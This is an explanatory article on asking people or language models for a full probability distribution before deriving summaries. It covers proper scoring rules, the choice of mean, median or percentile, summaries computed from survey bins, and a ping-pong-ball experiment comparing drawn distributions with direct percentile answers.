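# Asking for a full probability distribution before computing a summary: when it makes human and machine estimates more accurate

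## What does it mean to ask for a distribution first, and what counts as a more accurate answer?

In distribution-first elicitation, a person or a language model spreads probability over all the values an uncertain quantity could take, and an analyst then computes the number the decision needs, such as an average, a range or the chance of an extreme result. The usual alternative is to ask for that number directly. Statisticians, economists and psychologists have used both procedures with people for decades, and researchers have more recently tried them on language models. Whether asking for the distribution first gives better answers depends a good deal on what "better" means.

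### One question, four ways of asking

An analyst who wants to know how many millimeters of rain will fall in a certain town next month can ask the same person in four ways. The answers here are invented.

| What the analyst asks for | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| A best guess | 40 mm |
| A range that is 90% likely to contain the true value | 20 to 80 mm |
| A few percentiles | 5th: 20 mm; 50th: 45 mm; 95th: 85 mm |
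| Probabilities over bins | 0–20 mm: 10%; 20–40: 30%; 40–60: 20%; 60–80: 20%; 80–100: 10%; 100–120: 10% |

The guess, the range and the percentiles are direct estimates, because the respondent states them outright. The bins are intervals into which the analyst has divided the possible values. Their probabilities add up to 100% and form a distribution, which is a complete account of what could happen and how likely each possibility is. Any number the analyst computes from the distribution is a derived estimate.

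Several such numbers are common. The mode is the most probable value, which here lies in the 20–40 mm bin. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. If the probability lies evenly within each bin, the median here is 50 mm. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It is 54 mm here, a little above the median, because the small chance of a very wet month raises it. A percentile (some papers say "fractile" or "quantile") is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. Here the 5th percentile is 10 mm and the 95th is 110 mm. A tail probability is the chance of a result beyond some threshold, such as the 20% chance here of more than 80 mm of rain.

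The invented respondent contradicted herself. She gave 20 to 80 mm as her 90% range, but her bins put only 70% of the probability there and imply a 90% range of 10 to 110 mm. Real respondents are inconsistent too. Drawing on several reviews of the field, *A blueprint of ELI* (Van Lenthe, 1993) reports that different techniques elicit different distributions. This is why it can matter which question comes first.

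A best guess alone is the least informative of the four answers. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that it gives no indication of how far away the true value might plausibly be. Their chapter describes a widely used procedure for expert panels, in which the analyst normally asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and then constructs a distribution that matches them with as few other assumptions as possible. Percentile questions therefore also produce a distribution, but the analyst fills in most of it, whereas with bins the respondent does.

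Percentile questions can also produce misleading answers. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who answers 3, 3 and 10 for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Taken literally, this puts a 45% probability on the value being exactly 3, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity and is almost certainly not what the expert meant.

### Where the practice comes from

The earliest systematic work served Bayesian statistics, in which an analysis starts from a "prior", a distribution that describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data. When data are scarce, the prior has to come from a person's judgment. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, trace research on eliciting priors to the 1960s, and to the statistician Robert Winkler in particular. Winkler (1968), in *The consensus of subjective probability distributions*, considered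 a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must then merge their distributions. Elicitation has influenced everyday statistics less than its age might suggest. Mikkola and colleagues judge that only a tiny fraction of people who build probabilistic models use dedicated elicitation tools.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, asks economists to assign probabilities to ranges, or bins, of inflation and other variables. In 1976 Kabus described a similar exercise for interest rates a year ahead, with bins a quarter of a percentage point apart and probabilities that had to add up to 100%.

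Graphical tools spread from about 2000, although Van Lenthe had built one earlier. His program, ELI, displayed a curve of the points the respondent would earn for each possible true value, without showing any probabilities. The respondent chose the curve that best matched what they knew. In the Distribution Builder, which William Sharpe, Daniel Goldstein and Philip Blythe introduced in 2000, the respondent represents probabilities directly by dragging 100 markers, each worth 1%, into bins. Later designs used fewer markers or went back to typed percentages, as in SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), a 2010 method that researchers devised to reduce overconfidence.

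### Four outcomes that go by the name of accuracy

Suppose the respondent now forecasts rain in four towns. She first states a best guess and a 90% range for each. Later she fills in bins, and the analyst derives a median and a 90% range from them. These numbers are invented too.

| Town | Rain that fell | Stated guess and range | Derived median and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 mm | 50 (42 to 60) | 50 (25 to 85) |
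| B | 70 mm | 60 (50 to 75) | 62 (35 to 95) |
| C | 90 mm | 65 (50 to 80) | 64 (35 to 100) |
| D | 30 mm | 35 (25 to 45) | 36 (15 to 70) |

Accuracy can mean how close the point estimate is to the truth. By this measure, using bins did not improve accuracy, since the guesses and the medians both miss by 12.5 mm on average.

Another measure is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value. It rose from two of the four towns to all four. When 90% ranges contain the true value only 50% of the time, that is a standard sign of overprecision, which is excessive certainty about one's estimate. Van Lenthe reports a variant called the "surprise index", the percentage of true values that fall outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. It should be 2%, but he notes that values as high as 30% or 40% are common.

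Confidence in the best guess is a separate outcome. Suppose the respondent also rates her chance of being within 10 mm of the truth, and says 75% when she states her guesses but 90% after filling in the bins. Under both procedures, she was within 10 mm in three towns out of four. The 75% rating was right and the 90% rating was too high, so filling in the bins made her confidence less accurate even though it corrected her ranges.

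The quality of the whole distribution needs its own measure because it depends on every probability in the distribution, including those that no single range or guess reflects, such as the probability given to a very wet month.

A paper could truthfully report that asking for a distribution improved accuracy for these four towns, left it unchanged or reduced it, so readers learn very little from a claim that the method "works" without further detail.

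The hit rate needs particular suspicion, because anyone can raise it by widening the range. A forecast of between 0 and 10,000 mm never misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that a forecaster should make distributions as sharp (that is, as concentrated) as possible while keeping them consistent with what happens. For ranges they recommend the interval score, which charges for width and adds a penalty for each miss:

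Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range missed

Here α is the share of cases that the range is allowed to miss, which is 0.10 for a 90% range, so each millimeter of a miss adds 20 mm to the score. Lower scores are better. The stated ranges for the four towns average 83.25 mm and the derived ranges average 60 mm. In this case the derived ranges score better even though they are wider, mostly because of town C.

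Even the hit rate and average width together can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changed from step to step and compared three methods for producing 95% ranges, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three hit rates were within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest ranges (average width 3.79) had a worse interval score than the next narrowest (average width 4.00), because its ranges shrank to a point exactly when the uncertainty was greatest.

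### The measures and how to compute them

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the true values, whichever side they fall on:

MAE = (|estimate₁ − truth₁| + … + |estimateₙ − truthₙ|) / n

For the stated guesses in the table, it is (10 + 10 + 25 + 5) / 4 = 12.5 mm. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that a forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by reporting the median, and expected squared error by reporting the mean. This matters for derived estimates because much applied work grades means by absolute error. Lindgren doubts that this usually does much harm, since the mean and median tend to be close, but they can be far apart in a lopsided distribution.

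The Brier score grades the probability of a yes-or-no event. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an 80% probability of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. Some papers instead add up the squared gaps for all possible answers, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score when there are two answers. Lindgren treats the difference as a matter of tradition. It causes no problems within one paper, but a reader comparing scores across papers has to check which version each one used.

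Expected calibration error measures whether stated confidence matches results. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To compute the error, the analyst sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

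ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

If ten answers given with 90% confidence include seven correct ones, and ten given with 60% confidence include six, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. A forecaster can achieve a low error without being useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has an error close to zero in the long run but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that forecasts built from local historical averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

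The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution against the one value that turned out to be true:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here x is the true value, and F(y) is the probability the respondent gave to a result of y or less. The term 1{y ≥ x} equals 0 when y is below x and 1 otherwise. At each threshold y, the formula takes the Brier score for the question "will the result be y or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the quantity being estimated.

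Suppose 70 mm of rain fell on the town in the opening example. If we place each bin's probability at its midpoint, the CRPS is 20 × (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 20 × 0.58 = 11.6 mm, where 20 is the spacing of the midpoints. The sum in brackets is the ranked probability score, a measure for ordered bins that appears in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of the software package scoringrules.

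For a single number with no uncertainty attached, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery count this as an advantage because it puts point forecasts and distributions on one scale. But a distribution can score better than a point forecast without having a more accurate center. The bins have a median of 50 mm, and a bare guess of 50 mm would have scored 20 mm, far worse than the distribution's 11.6 mm. The distribution scores better only because it assigns probability to other values, while the CRPS scores the guess as if it were certain. When a paper finds that distributions beat point estimates on CRPS, it is worth checking whether the medians improved as well.

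### Why a proper scoring rule rewards an honest report

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports a probability r, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and no report can lower it. The second term is a penalty for departing from her belief, and it is zero only at r = 0.7. Reporting 100% would raise her expected score to 0.30. Without the squaring, the score would be the absolute gap between report and outcome, and her expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4r. She could then expect 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, so she would do better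 by overstating her confidence.

The same reasoning applies to whole distributions. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, wanted a rule that gives credit for probability placed near the true value. Several existing rules depended only on the height of the curve at the value that occurred. They instead applied a yes-or-no scoring rule at every threshold, scoring the forecast on whether the value would fall at or below it, and added up the results. With the Brier score as the yes-or-no rule, the total is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The expected score again splits into two parts, one that rewards honesty and one that rewards sharpness.

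Improper rules often look sensible but can do real damage. Lindgren's example adds the forecaster's predicted variance to the squared error. This seems to penalize both bias and uncertainty, but a forecaster scores best by reporting no uncertainty at all. Gneiting and Raftery found the same failure in 16,015 records of air pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came in sets of five whose spread was too small for the errors that occurred, so the two statisticians multiplied the spread by various factors to find the one with the best average score. Under the four proper rules they tried, the best factor was between 1.62 (for the CRPS) and 2.41. Under two intuitive but improper rules, it was 0.05 and 0.02, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts almost completely certain.

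This describes how a respondent should report to maximize her expected score, but people paid under such rules do not always report that way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, a leading method of paying people for their stated beliefs. They found that giving participants information about the incentives made them depart from the truth more often, with a systematic pull toward the center. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same economists reviewed the wider experimental literature and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Proper rules are still the right way to grade a distribution after the fact, but the evidence that announcing them in advance makes people more honest is much weaker.

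## How is a single number computed from a distribution, and why can it differ from a direct answer?

Most decisions call for one number, and a distribution offers several. Take a manager who must say how long a project will last. Her beliefs, again invented, are these:

| Duration in months | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

The mode is 4 months. The median is 5, since 40% of the probability lies below 5 and 40% above it. The mean is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.1 × 16 = 6.45 months, and the chance of more than 8 months is 25%. Two managers who share these beliefs could answer "four months" and "about six and a half" because one gives the mode and the other the mean.

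### Each penalty has its own best answer

The number the manager should give depends on how her errors are penalized. The table compares four answers. In the last column, the penalty is 4 units for each month the project runs past her forecast and 1 unit for each month it finishes early.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact hit | Expected cost if running late is four times as costly |
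|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mode) | 18.95 | 2.45 | **40%** | 9.80 |
| 5 (median) | 15.05 | **2.25** | 20% | 7.80 |
| 6.45 (mean) | **12.95** | 2.68 | 0% | 6.69 |
| 9 (80th percentile) | 19.45 | 3.95 | 15% | **6.05** |

Each answer is best in only one of the four columns. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) is the standard treatment of this subject, and the main proofs are short.

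For squared error, split the gap between an answer r and the outcome X into (r − mean) and (mean − X). Squaring the sum and averaging over the outcomes gives

Expected squared error = (r − mean)² + variance

The cross term is zero because (mean − X) averages to zero. As with the Brier score, only the first term depends on the answer r, and it is zero only when r is the mean. The variance, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, is 12.95 here.

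Raising the answer from 4 months toward 5 moves it away from outcomes that hold 40% of the probability and closer to outcomes that hold the other 60%, so the expected absolute error falls. Beyond 5 months, the proportions are reversed and the expected error rises. The median, 5 months, therefore minimizes expected absolute error.

Unequal costs change only the weights in that argument. Raising the answer keeps paying until the probability already passed, times the cost of an overestimate, equals the probability still ahead, times the cost of an underestimate. The best answer is then a percentile:

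Best percentile = cost of underestimating / (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

With costs of 4 and 1, this is 4/5, the 80th percentile, which is 9 months. Shops face this problem when they order stock, because a missed sale and an unsold item rarely cost the same. People seem to make such adjustments without any theory. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) describe someone who would normally estimate 10 days for a project, but who says 12 if finishing late would be worse than finishing early, and 8 if finishing early would be worse. They turned this into an elicitation method in which respondents give several estimates at once. Each estimate is paid under a rule that penalizes guessing too high and too low unequally, so each one corresponds to a different percentile.

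If only an exact hit counts, the best answer is the mode, the most probable value. But a continuous quantity has no chance of matching any exact number, so the penalty has to allow some margin. Gneiting shows that the best answer is then the midpoint of whichever interval of that width holds the most probability, which can differ from the mode. In the project example, if being within one month counts as a hit, 5 months succeeds 75% of the time, while the mode, 4 months, succeeds only 60% of the time. Statisticians have since proved that no penalty always makes the mode the single best answer for continuous quantities.

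Scoring a forecast with an error measure that doesn't match the summary it reports can make a good forecaster look worse than a useless one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean. An "optimist" said 5 every day and a "pessimist" said 0.05. On squared error, the informed forecaster did much better, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, because the distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean. Gneiting also included a forecaster who had the same knowledge but chose the best summary for each measure, and whose absolute error was 0.86.

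Companies often measure forecast accuracy by absolute percentage error, which is the miss divided by the true value. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. This measure favors low answers because the same miss counts for more when the true value is small. For the project, 4 months is a better answer under this measure than the median of 5.

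### "Your best estimate" names none of these

Questions rarely specify which summary to give or how errors will be penalized. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, 2022) uses an example from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations: "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in 4 months?" A respondent could reasonably give a mean, a median or a mode. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), who made the same complaint about professional forecasts and added that some forecasters may be giving percentiles other than the median. The ambiguity does no harm if the respondent's distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the mean, median and mode are then equal. For the project, the answer could be anything from 4 to 6.45 months.

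*What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019) gives partial evidence about which number people report. Laboratory participants were shown distributions and asked for their best guess of the next random draw. Most gave a number close to the mean, median or mode, and a majority of these were close to the mode. Almost 60% of the forecasts were based on a numerical value such as the mean or the mode, and only 5% on a percentile, which suggests that most people don't naturally use percentiles to sum up a distribution.

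*Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019) reports a companion experiment on whether better wording helps. Participants were asked to guess the next draw, to give one guess as close as possible to the next six draws, or to predict the mean or the median of the next six. Most answers to both "guess" questions were near the mode. When the question named the mean or the median, participants gave answers closer to it, and those who were more numerate or more experienced were more precise.

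In this research, people mostly reported modes when the question asked for a guess. Naming the summary in the question helped, though it did not make every answer precise. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, therefore overstate the finding when they cite it as showing that people report modes when asked for means or medians. An analyst who finds that derived means beat direct estimates should check what the direct question asked for. If it asked for a "best guess", part of the difference may be that respondents gave modes, and a clearer question might have removed that part with much less effort.

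The mean can be much higher than the median for quantities with a long upper tail. *Metaculus and medians*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, discusses a forecast of monkeypox infections with a published median of about 250,000. The mean of the same distribution was about 1,729,000, roughly seven times as high. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316. Medians keep a site's headline numbers from looking absurd, as the post acknowledges, but a reader who wants to know how many infections to expect on average needs the mean. Similarly, when a language model assigns probabilities to the scores from 1 to 9, an analyst has to choose between the average and the most probable score.

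### Some costs depend on the whole distribution

If the project's contract charges one unit for each month beyond the sixth, finishing in 9 months costs 3 units and finishing in 16 costs 10, so the expected cost is 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.45 units. A manager who calculates the cost from her mean of 6.45 months gets 0.45 units, less than a third of the expected cost. If she uses the median or the mode, she gets zero.

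The mean fails because fast and slow outcomes offset each other in it, while the contract pays nothing back for finishing early. If the project instead cost one unit for every month it lasted, the mean would give the right answer, 6.45. For any cost that climbs more steeply as the quantity grows, the figure calculated from the mean is either too low or correct, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The manager can't fix this with another formula based only on the mean, because a second project certain to take 6.45 months would have the same mean but a different expected cost, 0.45.

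She could avoid the problem by estimating the expected late charge directly. This is valid, but she would need a new estimate for every contract she considers. If she already has the distribution, she can calculate the charge instead. With a deadline of 8 months, for example, the expected charge is 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 8 = 0.95.

For a few summaries, an analyst who asks for the number directly has no proper way to reward or grade individual answers. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst cases, which risk managers often want. For the project, the slowest 25% of outcomes take 11.8 months on average. Gneiting proves that no penalty on a single reported number makes this average the best answer across a wide class of distributions. Eyting and Schmidt describe rewarding respondents for the whole distribution instead, then calculating whatever summary is needed. They also warn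 that communicating a whole distribution can be burdensome, or even impossible unless the analyst assumes something about its shape.

### Computing summaries from bins

So far the manager has given a probability for every possible duration. Surveys usually use bins, so the analyst learns how much probability lies in each interval but not where within it. Suppose her form has bins for 3 to 5 months, 5 to 7, 7 to 10, and 10 or more, each including its lower edge. She enters 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, all consistent with her beliefs.

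Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, sets out the usual steps for inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The mean treats all the probability in a bin as if it sat at the midpoint:

Mean = sum over bins of (midpoint × probability)

For the median, the analyst adds up probabilities from the bottom until they reach 50%, and then interpolates, assuming that probability lies evenly across that bin:

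Median = lower edge + (50% − probability below the bin) / (probability in the bin) × width

For the project, this gives a median of 5 + (10/35) × 2 = 5.57 months, while the true median is 5. The same method gives a 20% chance of more than 8 months instead of 25%, because it spreads the third bin's 15% evenly, while the manager had placed all of it on 9. The mode also depends on a convention, the simplest being the midpoint of the most probable bin, which gives 4 months. Vansteenberghe's formula moves it toward the side with more probability, giving 4.6.

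Narrower bins reduce these errors. *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes* (2014) applies the same arithmetic to income brackets and notes that midpoint estimates converge on the right value as the bins become narrower and more numerous. With bins about half a standard deviation wide, the bias in the variance is only about 2%. (The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance.)

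No such remedy exists for an end bin without a limit, because "10 months or more" has no midpoint until the analyst invents one. The choice matters little for some summaries and a great deal for others:

| Where the analyst closes the top bin | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected cost of months beyond 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 5.57 | 6.13 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
| 22 months | 5.57 | 6.58 | 3.49 | 1.38 |
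| 30 months | 5.57 | 6.98 | 4.60 | 1.78 |
| True value, from the full distribution | 5.00 | 6.45 | 3.60 | 1.45 |

The manager's answers are the same in every row, and so is the median. The mean moves by less than a month, but the standard deviation and the expected late charge almost double.

This problem affects many responses in real surveys. Krüger and Pavlova (2023), in *Quantifying subjective uncertainty in survey expectations*, examined 103,734 inflation forecasts from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, whose open-ended bins begin at 12% inflation and 12% deflation. About 37% of the forecasts used at least one of these bins. When they closed the bins at 16%, 20% and 38%, the average standard deviation of those forecasts was 4.96, 5.45 and 7.89 percentage points respectively. They found no rigorous justification for any one choice. Professional forecasters usually use the end bins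 less. The top bin in the European survey begins at about 5%, and Vansteenberghe closes it at 10.62%, the highest inflation rate in the sample. In 2022 and 2023, forecasters put so much probability in that bin that he advises reading the measured uncertainty only as an order of magnitude.

Assuming a shape for the tail does not necessarily help. Income researchers traditionally use a Pareto curve, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value. *Better estimates from binned income data* (2017) points out that the average of the top bin grows without limit as the power α approaches 1. For a bin that starts at 10, the average is 20 if α is 2 and 110 if α is 1.1. The paper favors the harmonic mean, an average less affected by large values, which gives 15 and 19 in these two cases. The harmonic mean is more stable, but it is not the ordinary mean of the bin.

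Analysts can also fit a smooth curve to all the bins and compute every summary from that. Krüger and Pavlova describe the common version, which fits a flexible single-peaked curve when a respondent uses three or more bins and a triangle when they use one or two. This avoids placing each bin's probability at its midpoint and gives any percentile or tail probability. But it cannot represent a forecast with two distinct scenarios, such as finishing in either 4 months or 16. The method also switches abruptly between triangle and curve, and about 30% of the consumers' one-year inflation forecasts used only one or two bins, so most of the detail in those fitted distributions comes from the triangle. Krüger and Pavlova propose a measure of uncertainty that needs no such assumptions. It multiplies the probability below each bin edge by the probability above it and adds up the results, which for the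 project gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.52. But it doesn't give a mean or percentile, and analysts cannot compare it across surveys with different bins.

A change in a survey's bins can look like a change in forecasters' beliefs. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters halved the width of its inflation bins in 2014, two years after the Federal Reserve announced a numerical inflation target. Vansteenberghe finds that the new bins, not the target, account for a break in measured uncertainty.

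### Errors in the belief and errors in reporting it

A direct estimate can be wrong because the respondent believes the wrong thing or because her answer misstates what she believes:

Answer − right answer = (answer − summary of her belief) + (summary of her belief − right answer)

The first bracket is the reporting error and the second is the belief error. Suppose comparable projects last 8 months on average, and the manager, asked for her mean, says 5. Her answer is 3 months too low. Her beliefs imply a mean of 6.45 months, so 1.45 months is reporting error and 1.55 is belief error. If asking for the distribution leaves her beliefs unchanged, it can remove at most the reporting error.

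Asking for a distribution may not remove all of the reporting error, because people misreport distributions too. If she forgets the 16-month scenario while filling in the form and puts its 10% on 9 months, the derived mean is 5.75, which is still better than 5. Better reporting can also make an individual answer less accurate, if the reporting error was making up for a mistaken belief. Had she carelessly answered 8 months, she would have been exactly right, and reporting her beliefs faithfully would have lowered the estimate to 6.45.

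Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe a person's belief, so the two errors are hard to tell apart. Experimenters separate them by controlling what participants know. Kröger and Pierrot's participants knew the distribution they were predicting from, so any difference between their answers and its mean came from how they summarized it. Crosetto and de Haan gave participants 15 or 45 seconds to copy a whole distribution that stayed on the screen, and paid them more for closer copies. Any mismatch was a reporting error, whether it came from haste, the shape of the distribution or the tool for entering it.

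If a respondent reports perfectly, asking for the distribution first doesn't change the estimate. Let F be her belief distribution and T the summary we want, such as the mean. She either computes T(F) herself and reports it, or reports F and lets the analyst compute T(F). The manager's mean is 6.45 months either way, provided that the form records her full distribution. A derived estimate can therefore differ from a direct one only if she misreports the summary or the distribution, the analyst's bins lose information, or filling in the distribution changes what she believes.

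## Do people give more accurate means and percentiles when they draw the whole distribution?

In the main experiment on this question, people who drew the distribution of numbers they had just seen made less than half as much error on its percentiles as people who were asked for the percentiles directly. Drawing had a smaller advantage for the mean, and much of its advantage for percentiles seems to have come from people misunderstanding the direct questions.

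### A minute of numbers

To judge whether people draw distributions accurately, researchers need to know the correct distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, therefore controlled what participants saw. They paid 619 adults a flat fee through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Participants imagined a very large bag of ping-pong balls, each with a number from 1 to 10 on it. The numbers on 100 balls then flashed across the screen, one every 600 milliseconds. Each participant saw one of six sets of numbers, in one of two fixed orders. Two sets were concentrated at one end of the scale, two leaned toward one end, one was symmetrical and one was flat.

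Participants then made predictions about another 100 balls from the same bag. One randomly chosen group saw ten columns, one for each number, and clicked to place 100 virtual balls in them. Four other groups answered direct questions:

- One group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. These are percentiles in everyday language.
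- One group gave the mean, with its formula on the screen.
- One group gave the "average", without a formula.
- One group considered a single new ball. They gave a value they were 90% certain it would equal or exceed, and another they were 90% certain it would not exceed. Together the two values mark off an 80% range.

The right answers were simply the summaries of the numbers each participant had already seen. Goldstein and Rothschild checked this by simulating further draws, which gave the same summaries after rounding. One of the six sets looked like this:

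| Number on the ball | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 11 | 23 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here the 11th ball is a 1, the 50th is a 3, the 90th is a 6, and the mean is 3.36. Anyone who reproduced the set exactly would have got all four right without knowing what a percentile is.

### Smaller errors on almost every measure

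| Measure | Drew the distribution | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual percentile answers, in points on the 1–10 scale | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Percentile answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Percentile answers wrong by 3 points or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error after averaging participants' percentile answers | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Share of the true distribution inside the 80% range | about 82% | 48% to 65% |
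| Change in the average percentile answer between the two orders | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The fourth row concerns the accuracy of groups. Averaging people's answers cancels errors that point in different directions but leaves the errors they share. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the individual and group figures for direct answers, but its other passages make clear which is which.)

Direct answers crowded toward the middle of the scale. When the right answer rose by one point, the derived percentiles rose by 0.91 points on average and the direct answers by 0.52. Individual errors were larger for direct answers at all seven percentiles, by 87% (for the 11th ball) to 302% (for the 100th).

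When participants were asked for the "mean", their direct answers had 70% more error than the means derived from drawings. They missed by 1.58 points on average, which implies an error of about 0.93 for the derived means. Participants asked for the "average" missed by 1.36, or about 46% more than the derived means. The median error was the same for both wordings, so a few very inaccurate answers probably explain the difference.

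Goldstein and Rothschild knew the whole distribution, so they could calculate how much of it each range covered. With ordinary forecasts, a researcher has only the hit rate over many questions. The derived ranges missed the 80% target by an average of 8 percentage points, so their average coverage of 82% doesn't come from ranges that were far too wide canceling others that were far too narrow. The directly stated ranges missed the target by an average of 34 points, or 22 after excluding people who gave their two values in the wrong order. All of these figures make respondents look slightly more accurate than they were, because a range in whole numbers often fits several percentiles and the researchers chose the interpretation that favored the respondent.

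The order effect is less certain. The order in which the numbers appeared should not affect people's answers, and the drawings differed less between the two orders than the direct answers did. But different people saw each order, with only about ten people for each combination of set, order and type of question, so the groups would differ somewhat by chance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the averages of two groups of ten would typically differ by about 0.7 points even if order had no effect. Direct answers varied more from person to person, so part of the larger difference between their averages is probably due to chance.

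### Most direct answers were out of order

About 60% of the people who gave the seven percentiles contradicted themselves. For example, they might give the 50th ball a lower number than the 26th, although they were supposed to imagine the balls lined up from smallest to largest.

When Goldstein and Rothschild removed these people, the error of the remaining direct answers was about 1.2 points, 26% larger than the drawings' 0.94. Removing the confused answers eliminated almost four-fifths of the original gap, and all of the gap for group averages. Even before this, the group averages for the mean and for the ends of the range did not differ significantly between the methods, although the drawings had somewhat smaller errors. The experiment compared only six sets of numbers, so it could have missed a moderate difference in these averages.

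The remaining 26% gap probably understates the benefit of drawing, because the comparison includes only the direct respondents who gave consistent answers but everyone who drew, including people whom the percentile questions would have confused. Drawings can't be filtered the same way, since percentiles computed from a drawing are always in order.

Even so, the filtered results suggest that much of the benefit came from avoiding a question that people did not understand. Some participants may have taken "the 1st ball from the left" to mean another random ball, and so would have given middling numbers in no particular order, which is roughly the pattern in the data. A practice question or an error message might have prevented many of these mistakes, but the experiment had neither, so we can't tell from it how drawing compares with well-explained percentile questions.

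Drawing is still a good practical choice for an online survey with untrained respondents. For the same number of recruits, it produced two and a half times as many usable answers after filtering as the percentile questions did, and the individual answers were more accurate.

### A test of reporting more than of forecasting

The participants had just seen 100 examples from the distribution they were describing, so the experiment tested how well people remember and report a distribution. It provides little evidence about how well they forecast something they have never observed, such as next year's inflation.

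Goldstein and Rothschild acknowledge that people usually rely on information from days, weeks or months ago, and that the accuracy of the two methods may decline at different rates as memories fade. The task also suited drawing a distribution, because there were only ten possible values and the form had a column for each. The form therefore lost no information, and it had none of the open-ended bins that cause trouble in surveys of inflation expectations.

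It is also unclear which part of the drawing task helped. Participants who drew saw a picture take shape, worked with counts of balls, had to account for all 100, and could not give contradictory answers. The range question asked for values at "90% certain", and this wording may have contributed to its poor results. The percentile questions already described balls in a row, so counts alone are unlikely to explain the gap there. A group that typed a number of balls for each value, without seeing a picture, would have helped separate the remaining explanations.

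Goldstein and Rothschild think participants most likely remembered the numbers fairly accurately, and the direct questions distorted what they reported. They also consider that people's memories may have been poor and that the tool somehow corrected them, as a spelling checker does for a bad speller. They doubt this because drawing improved some ten measures, as well as the ranges' coverage and the order effects. This argument is weaker than it seems, because all of those measures came from the same drawings, so whatever made the drawings accurate would have improved every summary.

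Other research also suggests that people's direct answers can be worse than their knowledge. In four experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that participants sometimes guessed values that, when probed, they showed they knew were the least likely. But Goldstein and Rothschild suggest another explanation for the results of their ball experiment. Having to place 100 balls may have made people search their memories more thoroughly, in which case drawing the distribution improved what they believed as well as how they reported it.

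### The two-step test

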